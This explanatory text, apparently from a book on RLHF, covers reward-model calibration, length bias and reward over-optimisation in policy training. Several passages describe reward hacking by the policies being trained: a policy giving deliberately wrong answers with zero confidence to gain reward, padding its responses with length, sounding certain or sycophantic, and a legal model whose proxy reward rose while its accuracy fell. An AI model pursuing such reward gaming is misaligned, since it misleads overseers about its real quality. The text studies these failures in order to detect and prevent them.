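AUC is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ordinary PPO lowered ECE in more than half of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompting style, including this one, partly because accuracy improved. Leng and colleagues nonetheless summarise their results as showing that ordinary PPO worsens calibration.

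The third row is stronger evidence for their explanation. When the training prompts asked for a confidence score and the ordinary reward model scored the answers, average stated confidence (calculated as accuracy plus ECE) rose to almost 100% and no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In this setup, the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher could directly affect the policy's stated confidence.

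### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, PPO-M and PPO-C. PPO-M retrains the reward model on pairs of identical responses with different confidence scores. The high-confidence copy should score higher if labelers preferred the response, and the low-confidence copy should score higher if they rejected it. This requires no answer key, but labelers can prefer a false response, and the reward model then learns to favour confidence in it.

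PPO-C changes the reward during training instead:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

where r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, m is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If r̂ is 1.5 and m is 1.0, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 1.9, and stating 20% lowers it to 1.2. The running average mixes prompts, so the method relies on the score levels that pairwise training leaves arbitrary. A good answer to a prompt with low scores could lose reward for being confident.

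PPO-C also gives the policy no incentive to state an exact probability. The reward is linear in s, so the policy does best by claiming complete certainty when it expects an above-average score and no certainty when it expects a below-average one. The low ECE in the table suggests that training ended well before the policy reached these extremes. AUC was the same as for ordinary PPO, so on this test PPO-C mainly lowered confidence overall and did not help the policy recognise its mistakes.

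When the correct answer is known, developers can reward a policy for stating honest probabilities. Let s be the policy's stated confidence, and let z be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A policy that is right with probability p maximises the expected value of −(s − z)² by stating s = p. If this is the only reward, however, an honest policy with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.24, but it can get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows experimentally that it can occur on practical datasets. Adding 1 point for a correct answer fixes the problem in this example, because the expected reward for honesty rises to 0.36 while the deliberate mistake still earns 0.

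The same paper proves that a reward scheme that lets the policy abstain can also avoid the problem. The policy receives nothing for declining to answer, a fixed reward for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong one. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only if the policy has more than a 75% chance of being right. In the experiments, some reward schemes tended to produce overconfidence and others underconfidence, so the choice of scheme matters even when none encourages wrong answers.

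A policy that almost always claims 95% confidence gives these rewards few other confidence levels to reinforce, as with overconfidence after too much SFT. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds a fine-tuning stage before RL. This stage derives confidence targets from the model's own sampled answers and trains the model on the confidence statement without making it imitate incorrect reasoning. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved calibration and how well confidence separated right from wrong answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's remaining errors after calibration training came with low stated confidence, which is more useful to a reader than uniformly lower confidence.

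### Recalibration on held-out data

Developers can also correct a model's probabilities after training. For a policy, they usually use temperature scaling, which divides the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, by one number chosen on held-out questions. This changes the model's confidence but not its most probable answer. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes temperature scaling as often more effective than changes to training such as label smoothing.

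*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates models without labelled questions by using a better-calibrated pretrained model as a guide. With Gemma-3-12B as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. On medical exam questions, the ECE of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with SFT and DPO fell from 25.2% to 5.4%.

For a reward model, the corresponding method is Platt scaling, which replaces σ(gap) with σ(a × gap + b) and fits a and b to held-out labels. *WildReward* (2026) fits them on half of one RM-Bench section and reports an ECE below 3% on the other half. Policy training can use only a, by multiplying every reward by it, because b is added to the gap between two responses and can't be reproduced by changing how each response is scored on its own.

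This kind of recalibration corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence. It can't reverse a wrong ranking or establish a common score level across prompts, and an adjustment fitted to pooled labels may still be wrong for each labeler group. It also relies on future responses resembling those used for the fit. Suppose developers set a to 0.37, so that a gap of 1.1 correctly implies a 60% preference, and PPO then trains the policy to use a phrase that the reward model overrates. Among new pairs with the same gap, labelers might prefer the higher-scoring response only half the time, which would make the prediction 10 percentage points too high. Developers would still measure no error on the original held-out set, because few of its responses contain that phrase.

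Developers can detect this by having labelers compare new pairs from the current policy and then refitting *a*. A smaller value means that the same difference in reward now predicts a weaker preference. If the value is near zero, differences in reward no longer predict preferences, so rescaling can't help and the reward model needs training on the new pairs.

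## Sensitivity to response length

Reward models have often overrated response length. A longer response can deserve a higher score because it has room for more facts, steps and caveats, but labelers may also choose it because it looks thorough, whether or not they have read it all. The labels are the same in either case, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward length itself. PPO then makes long responses more probable. If the final judge also favours length, the win rate rises with the reward, and the usual scores don't reveal the problem.

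Extra words in a response are useful if they give the reader something they need, and padding if the reader could delete them without losing anything. If a prompt asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career, a response could use 60 more words to give an example of each idea, or to restate the question and summarise the answer. Both add the same length, so a test for length bias has to take account of what the extra words contain.

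### Ranking accuracy by length

Developers can start by splitting the test pairs according to whether the better response is the longer one. Suppose a reward model is right on 85% of the pairs where the better response is longer and 55% of those where it is shorter. If the better response is longer in 70% of the test pairs, the model's overall accuracy is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 55, or 76%. On a balanced set, with half the pairs of each kind, its accuracy is 70%. A rule that always picks the longer response would score 50% on the balanced set and 70% on the original one, only six points below the reward model.

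The 30-point difference between the two kinds of pair doesn't prove bias, because pairs in which the shorter response is better may be harder to judge. Comparing labelers' consistency on each kind would help check this. If the two kinds are equally hard, the score gaps are normally distributed, and the whole difference comes from a constant bonus for the longer response, removing the bonus would give an accuracy of about 72% on both kinds. That would raise accuracy by two points on the balanced set but lower it by four on the original one, so a developer who checked the correction only on the original set would probably reject it.

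### Length in the summarisation experiments

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the influence of length by keeping only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Their policies still learned to write longer summaries than the human ones, because labelers preferred them. To estimate how much this contributed, the team fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices, using the identity of each policy and the logarithm of the length ratio. In symbols,

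log-odds(A preferred to B) = a_A − a_B + γ ln(L_A / L_B)

where a_A and a_B are constants for the two policies, L_A and L_B are the lengths of their summaries, and γ is the estimated effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term. Suppose A's summaries are 1.5 times as long as B's and win 65% of the time, and γ is 0.7. Length then accounts for 0.28 of the log-odds of 0.62, and the length-controlled win rate is 58%.

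With this control, the feedback-trained models' win rate against human-written summaries fell by about five points. Labelers still preferred summaries from the largest model (6.7 billion parameters) about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and supervised models, so a win rate that ignored length would have overstated the improvement.

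The team also tested the reward model on small edits. Labelers improved existing summaries, and other people compared each edited version with the original without knowing which was which. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A table in the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for shortening edits, 76.2% for people and 66.0% for the reward model. For lengthening edits, it gives 88.6% and 89.2%. People therefore preferred shortening edits less often than lengthening ones by 12 percentage points, and the reward model scored them higher less often by 23 points. The gap among people could reflect a bias towards length or less effective shortening edits. It is about half the size of the reward model's gap, and the rest of that gap was a fault of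 the reward model.

### A reward based only on length

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*, tested how far a policy could improve if length were the only thing it learned to change. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model, for three tasks: answering general questions (WebGPT), answering technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). For each task they ran PPO once with a trained reward model and once with the reward

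R(y) = 1 − |L(y) / N − 1|

where L(y) is the response's length and N is a target. With a target of 200 tokens, a response of 100 tokens earns 0.5 and one of 200 tokens earns 1, whatever they contain. The win rates below come from a panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, that judged responses to 500 prompts per task.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preference labels | People | Upvotes | Prompts written to produce better and worse responses |
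| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Standard PPO's win rate against the SFT model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only PPO's win rate against the SFT model | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only PPO's win rate against standard PPO | 48% | 43% | 48% |

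The length-only reward reproduced most of the gains from the trained reward models. The preference labels favoured longer responses only slightly, especially in WebGPT, yet the reward models' scores followed length closely. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after standard PPO, only 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from longer responses.

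Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. When the researchers took the longest of eight responses from the SFT model, those responses were longer than the ones from length-only PPO on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons with ordinary SFT responses, so training on length must have changed something else as well. On Stack, the policy optimised against the trained reward model was also clearly better in the direct comparison. The simulated judges may have favoured length themselves, but the researchers caution that the longer answers were often more informative.

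Another result suggests that much of the added length contributed little that the judges valued. On WebGPT, standard PPO raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens. A version that standardised the rewards during training averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO, well within the margin of error of 50%.

### Current reward models

The reward models in those experiments are now old. Developers have since curated training data to reduce the preference for long responses, and in some cases have reversed it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model should score the verbose correct answer above the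 incorrect one as often as it does the shorter correct answer.

All five failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when both were of ordinary length, but it often scored the correct answer higher when that answer was verbose. Several newer models instead penalised verbosity, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. One of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Its scores still correlated positively with length (0.27) on RewardBench 2's responses. A reward model can therefore penalise verbosity when the content is fixed and still give longer responses higher scores on average, perhaps because the better responses in a benchmark are often longer.

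Those mathematics answers are short by current standards. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on responses that averaged roughly 3,000 tokens. The models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution in mathematics, and pick the best of four responses in question answering, writing from retrieved documents, chat, and creative or expository writing. A 3-billion-parameter Skywork model had the best overall score, 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6%. The Skywork model scored 87.5% on question answering but only 57.3% on writing from retrieved documents, a large weakness that its overall score doesn't show.

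The preferred responses were longer on average in every part of the benchmark. Huang and colleagues argue that this need not be a bias, since detail matters in long-form writing. But in the four non-mathematical parts, GPT-4o scored the responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the choices, so any preference those judges have for length also affects the labels. The preferred responses in these parts were 33% to 55% longer than the rejected ones, compared with only 5% longer in the mathematics part, where a check of the solution determined the labels. This difference could come from the judges, the tasks, or the stronger models that wrote most of the preferred responses. Knowing the score of a rule that always picks the longest response would help to interpret the results.

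Huang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can detect errors in long responses. They generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each, inserting false or harmful statements into one and comparable harmless statements into the other, so the copies hardly differed in length. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as responses grew, even though the number of inserted errors rose from one in the shortest to eight in the longest. It was also worse at detecting errors in the middle. An older Skywork reward model that outputs only a score was much less affected by length, but it was better at detecting errors near the end. A reward model can therefore be inaccurate on long responses without preferring length, and a length correction would not fix this.

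### Matched pairs and minimal edits

The simplest control is to compare only responses of similar length. This assumes that what makes one response better in these pairs also matters when lengths differ. But such a test excludes pairs in which one response uses 100 extra words to cover a step that the other leaves out. A reward model trained only on matched pairs would have no evidence about when extra detail justifies a longer response.

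Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by grouping pairs by how much the responses differed in length, then discarding examples until the longer response won as often as it lost in each group. The reward models' correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but their accuracy also fell, by about nine points on WebGPT and eight on Stack. Part of this loss may come from having less data, and part from test sets in which the longer response still won more often. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. The researchers did not train a policy with the balanced WebGPT reward model because its accuracy was too close to chance.

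Balancing preference data so that longer responses win as often as they lose over-corrects if longer responses are better for some kinds of prompt. If users asking for a tutorial need the more detailed answer 80% of the time, a balanced training set misrepresents what they need.

Minimal edits, such as those in the summarisation experiment, control the content more closely, provided that the edit changes only what the developers intended. The verbose mathematics answers came from a language model told to expand a correct solution, and the expansion may have made some of them awkward or confusing. A penalty for verbosity might then be partly justified, though it should not rank a wrong answer first. Fein and colleagues allow rewards to be related to length in general, but they want length to have no effect on the reward when answers are equally correct. That standard would over-correct for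 a pupil who benefits from a fuller explanation.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a public benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' responses with a baseline's. Models could raise their win rates on the original version by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. It then predicts what the judge would have chosen if the lengths had been equal, and averages the results. This raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

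The control assumes that the regression describes the effect of length correctly, including at equal lengths. If one model nearly always writes twice as much as the baseline, few comparisons are at equal length, and the prediction depends on extrapolation. The effect of length can also differ between models. For summaries of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that 100 more characters would raise a rating on a seven-point scale by 0.87 for their 6.7-billion-parameter policy, whose summaries averaged 175 characters. For the reference summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the estimate was 0.14. Extra length can add more to a short summary, so a single coefficient for both would over-correct one and under-correct the other.

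Adjusting ratings for length by regression can remove credit for useful information as well as for padding. In the same experiment, an article's first three sentences had an average rating of 6.23, against 5.54 for the reference summaries, but were 50% longer. Adjusting for length lowered their rating to 5.68, which removed about 80% of the advantage. Stiennon and colleagues attribute part of that advantage to better coverage of the article. The adjusted rating gives a fair comparison for readers with limited space, but it understates the value of the longer summaries to readers who want the details.

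A policy can also exploit the controlled score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% when the researchers changed only the length they asked for. They argue that many requests have no well-defined expected length, and recommend stating a limit in the prompt. Judges can then compare responses written to the same limit, which removes the ambiguity but does not test whether a policy chooses a suitable length when the user hasn't specified one.

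### Reward models that separate length from quality

Developers can also try to correct the reward model itself. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and score in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, so that policy training can use the quality score alone. It compares the resulting policies by how well they score at each level of verbosity, which is more informative than a single win rate. This method assumes that quality can be measured independently of length. If better answers to a kind of prompt are longer because they contain necessary detail, training the quality score to be unrelated to length can stop it from rewarding that detail.

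*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, because a fixed penalty per word may be too strong at some lengths and too weak at others. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) leaves the trained reward model unchanged, estimates the bias from a batch of scored responses, and corrects for it. Both methods still require a judgement about how much of the relation between length and reward is bias.

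A correction fitted to responses from many different prompts can also favour shorter responses when length had no effect on the scores within each prompt. Suppose a simple question has responses of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 1, and an essay prompt has responses of 500 and 600 tokens that both score 3. Length makes no difference to the score on either prompt. But a line fitted to all four responses rises by 0.47 points per 100 tokens, and subtracting it gives the shorter response the higher score on both prompts. Pairwise training does not determine how score levels compare between prompts, so part of the relation that this method removes may be meaningless.

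*Reward Bias Substitution* found such over-correction when it applied *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to five reward models. With all responses to AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four recent reward models ended with a negative correlation, and in three of them it was further from zero than before the correction. The correlation within prompts is the relevant one for best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to the same prompt. On GSM8K, the correction lowered one reward model's best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 points.

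Fein and colleagues instead look for length inside the reward model. They average the model's internal activations for verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to unit length to get a direction p. Before the model computes a score, they replace its activation h with

h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. This brought the accuracies on verbose and concise mathematics answers closer together, whichever way the original bias went. In best-of-64 sampling, the average size of the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

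The method assumes that the direction represents verbosity and little else. A direction learned from mathematics could also partly represent thoroughness, and removing it could penalise thorough explanations where users want them. For the AlpacaEval test, the researchers fitted a new direction to other AlpacaEval prompts, so the result does not show that one length correction works for every task.

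### Length penalties during policy training

A penalty on each token is easier to apply than a new reward model, but it treats useful words and padding alike. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports what happened when researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by GRPO with the reward

r(x, y) − λ L(y) / 100

where L(y) is the number of tokens. At λ = 8, a response has to gain 8 points of reward to justify another 100 tokens. As λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers to trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty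 caused the decline.

One explanation is that a policy can shorten its answers by leaving out expressions of doubt. Reward models often score direct answers higher even without a length penalty. Fein and colleagues found that adding an expression of uncertainty to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The length penalty would then add to the incentive to sound certain.

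Disagreeing with a user may also take more words than agreeing. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A strong length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic replies, although the GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy. Length also varies with formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as separate biases. A policy that can't earn reward by writing more might use these instead.

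A fixed set of test pairs can't reveal such substitutions, because they appear only in what the policy writes after the correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using the corrected reward model in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length and correctness. Developers should include prompts that call for detailed answers, where a drop in correctness or coverage would indicate that the policy has cut useful content as well as padding.

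## Testing policies under increasing optimisation

Suppose a policy finishes training with an average reward of 2.0, up from 0 for the fine-tuned model. Labelers might have liked each checkpoint better than the last, or they might have liked the policy best when its reward was 1.2 and found every later checkpoint worse. The final reward is the same in both cases. Training favours responses that the reward model overrates, so these responses become increasingly common in the policy's output. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

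A single win rate at the end of training is informative but can mislead. A policy might beat the fine-tuned model 60% of the time when a checkpoint from halfway through the run might have won 68%. Developers therefore save the policy at many points during training, measure both the proxy reward and an independent judgment of quality at each, and plot the two against the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model.

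If the gap between the curves widens while both rise, the policy is still improving, but the proxy overstates by how much. Over-optimisation begins where quality stops rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model keeps improving only on its training distribution. An over-optimised policy can also earn high rewards on new prompts, because the reward model makes the same mistakes there, so testing on held-out prompts is not enough to reveal the problem.

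### Summarisation policies at several KL penalties

Stiennon and colleagues produced an early curve of this kind with human judges. They trained a series of summarisation policies with PPO against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers' preference fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, so a developer who chose among the heavily optimised policies by reward model score would have tended to pick the worse ones.

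The team's later reward models still agreed with labelers on 62% of pairs from a feedback-trained policy, so training with human feedback does not by itself make a reward model useless. The extent of optimisation and the quality of the reward both matter. When the team used best-of-n sampling to maximise ROUGE, a word-overlap score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models. Peak quality is therefore a fairer way to compare two rewards than their agreement with labelers on a fixed set of pairs.

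### Gold reward models and fitted curves

Tracing such curves for dozens of reward models would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, held out 10%, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold model's scores throughout.

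Their curves use the distance d = √KL. The Anthropic team gives a reason for the square root in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For small changes to a policy, reward rises in proportion to the change but KL rises with its square, so reward should rise roughly in a straight line against √KL. The team's own training curves did so approximately. For the gold reward, however, Gao and colleagues found that the line bends:

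Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes it (this β is not the KL coefficient). Both depend on the reward model and the method, so developers have to fit them separately for each combination.

For best-of-n, there is no need to estimate the divergence, because it depends only on n:

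KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The slope of the gold curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α / (2β) = 2, where KL is 4 and the gain is 1. Setting KL to 4 in the last formula gives an n of about 147.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
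| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Sixteen responses give 90% of the largest possible gain, and getting the last 10% takes nine times as much sampling. Going somewhat past the peak does little harm, but with 60,000 responses a third of the gain is lost.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and it is much more sensitive to the coefficients. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the gold reward peaks at a KL of 7.4. With β at 0.4, it peaks at a KL of 20. A developer who fits the curve to a few early checkpoints and extrapolates could therefore stop far too soon or far too late.

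Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using only data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. They are less confident in the reinforcement learning formula near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so policies could move further before quality fell. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than guessing. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

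KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing different optimisation methods. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to quality. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

The KL penalty gave less protection than intended. At any given KL, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold reward, though the penalty raised the proxy reward. It affected quality much as stopping earlier would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds generally, policies trained with different penalties trace roughly the same quality curve as checkpoints from a single run.

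Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline in quality to responses that no longer resemble the reward model's training pairs, where features that once indicated quality stop doing so. Random errors in the reward model do not explain the decline. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gap between them widens but the gold reward never declines.

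As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the gold and proxy models may share errors that human judges do not make. Real quality could therefore peak earlier than these curves suggest, so a team should not base a stopping rule on their α and β values.

### Tests on newer models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the same design with newer models. The gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the test set has 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The experiment measures the peak gold reward reached with M comparisons in the training data. For the smallest proxy, this peak followed a + b√(log M) almost exactly as M grew from 600 to 300,000, with an R² of 0.992. On this curve, increasing M from 3,000 to 30,000 raises the peak about as much as increasing it from 30,000 to 300,000.

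A curve in log M fitted the smallest proxy nearly as well (0.990), so it is less certain that the growth follows a square root than that it is slow. The accompanying theory implies that the KL a developer allows should also grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But the experiment selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and trained no policies. Because n stopped at 8,192, the highest gold reward recorded for a good proxy may also be below the true peak.

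*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) refines the square-root rule for the reward being optimised. For the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty, the expected gain equals the penalty's coefficient times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Developers can estimate this gain from the starting model's samples before any training. The paper also proves that the gap between proxy and gold reward depends on the proxy's mean squared error and grows as the penalty weakens. The proof assumes that the proxy's errors average to zero, so it doesn't cover a reward model that consistently favours confident answers.

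*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much faster failure in a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. The table shows three checkpoints from the beginning of a 476-step run. The last column measures how lawyerly the responses look.

| Step | Approximate KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions | Lawyerly style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.890 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.916 |
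| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.937 |

The proxy reward rose while the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and corrected only four of the original model's mistakes. The trained model's answers had more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average. Plotting accuracy from the start would have given developers reason to stop the run after less than a tenth of its steps.

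The small KL values did not indicate a problem. They may be per-token averages, which training software often records, whereas the formulas above use the divergence over whole responses. An average of 0.0073 per token would amount to about 2.2 over a 300-token answer. Developers who compare KL between runs need to check which version each run uses.

### Keeping the evaluator independent

The quality curve is informative only if its judge doesn't share the reward model's errors. The most direct way to measure quality is to collect fresh human labels on responses sampled from the current policy. At each checkpoint, labelers compare these responses with those of a fixed baseline, without knowing which is which. The fixed baseline makes win rates comparable across checkpoints.

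Detecting a decline in win rate takes many labels. With 500 independent comparisons per checkpoint, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not the start of a decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in win rate from 65% to 60%, developers need roughly 1,500 comparisons at each of the two checkpoints. If they use these labels to pick the best of ten checkpoints, chance will have slightly inflated the winner's measured win rate, so they should confirm it with a new batch of comparisons.

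A second reward model can score a policy between human evaluations. The Anthropic team split its comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. It optimised policies against a "train" model and scored them with a "test" model, using seven sizes of policy and seven sizes of test model from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but the test score later fell behind, at about 150,000 training samples in the run that Lambert reproduces. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

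Such a split detects errors that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on, but not errors common to both halves, such as a preference for confident mistakes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that the two models may fail in correlated ways. Using a different base model and a different group of labelers for the test model would make shared errors less likely, though not errors that nearly all human raters make.

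Developers also have to keep the test model out of training decisions. If they repeatedly use its scores to choose settings and checkpoints, they gradually optimise against it as well. Similarly, once a team adds fresh labels to the reward model's training data, it needs others for testing.

Retraining on fresh labels is still worthwhile. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold reward. In the example with β at 0.5, using two rounds would raise the gain at the original peak distance from about 1.4 to 2.3. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add up across rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work in which retraining slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller gains with each round.

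The survey also describes an experiment in which generative reward models that reasoned before judging consistently did better on validation tasks than versions that gave only an answer. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers optimised policies against the reward models. As with ranking accuracy, a better result on fixed pairs did not guarantee a better policy.

An average over all prompts can hide over-optimisation on some of them. In an earlier phase of the Anthropic project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. When the team separated the scores, the policy's responses to harmful prompts scored at the extreme upper end of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. It was over-optimised for harmlessness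 and probably under-optimised for helpfulness.

The labels contributed to this because the harmlessness data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Checking whether a policy's scores have moved beyond the range in the comparison data requires no new labels and shows where the reward model is extrapolating.

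### Mismatch on the policy's responses

Some of the reward model's errors are present before optimisation starts. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models and ten policies of varying quality from LLaMA2-7B, using questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and ran PPO on their combinations. Better reward models and better starting policies generally improved the results, but beyond a certain quality, further improvements in either made no difference.

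To find out why, they took 1,000 instructions from the reinforcement learning dataset and had two of the starting policies answer each one. People chose the better answer without knowing which policy had written it, and the best of the ten reward models scored both. The reward model's scores contradicted people's preferences 35% of the time according to the abstract, and about 40% according to the section on the experiment. The same reward model reliably distinguished the dataset's reference answers from worse ones, so the problem was in scoring the policies' own answers.

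Disagreement among annotators also accounts for part of the mismatch. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed on about 27% of pairs. If the annotators in this experiment were equally consistent and made independent errors, the reward model would have been wrong about the better answer on roughly 28% to 35% of the pairs. The mismatch was also measured on policies that had not yet gone through PPO, so it reflects the errors available for a policy to exploit, and the rate after training could be higher.

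When Lu and colleagues removed the instructions on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed, PPO produced a significantly better policy. They then built an automatic version of the test, called SEAM. For each instruction, it collects responses that the reward model misjudges, multiplies the size of each error by the probability that the policy would write that response, and adds up the results. Filtering the training instructions with this score improved results by 4.5%. Removing difficult instructions protects the training run, but users will still send them, so the final evaluation has to include them.

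### Direct preference optimisation

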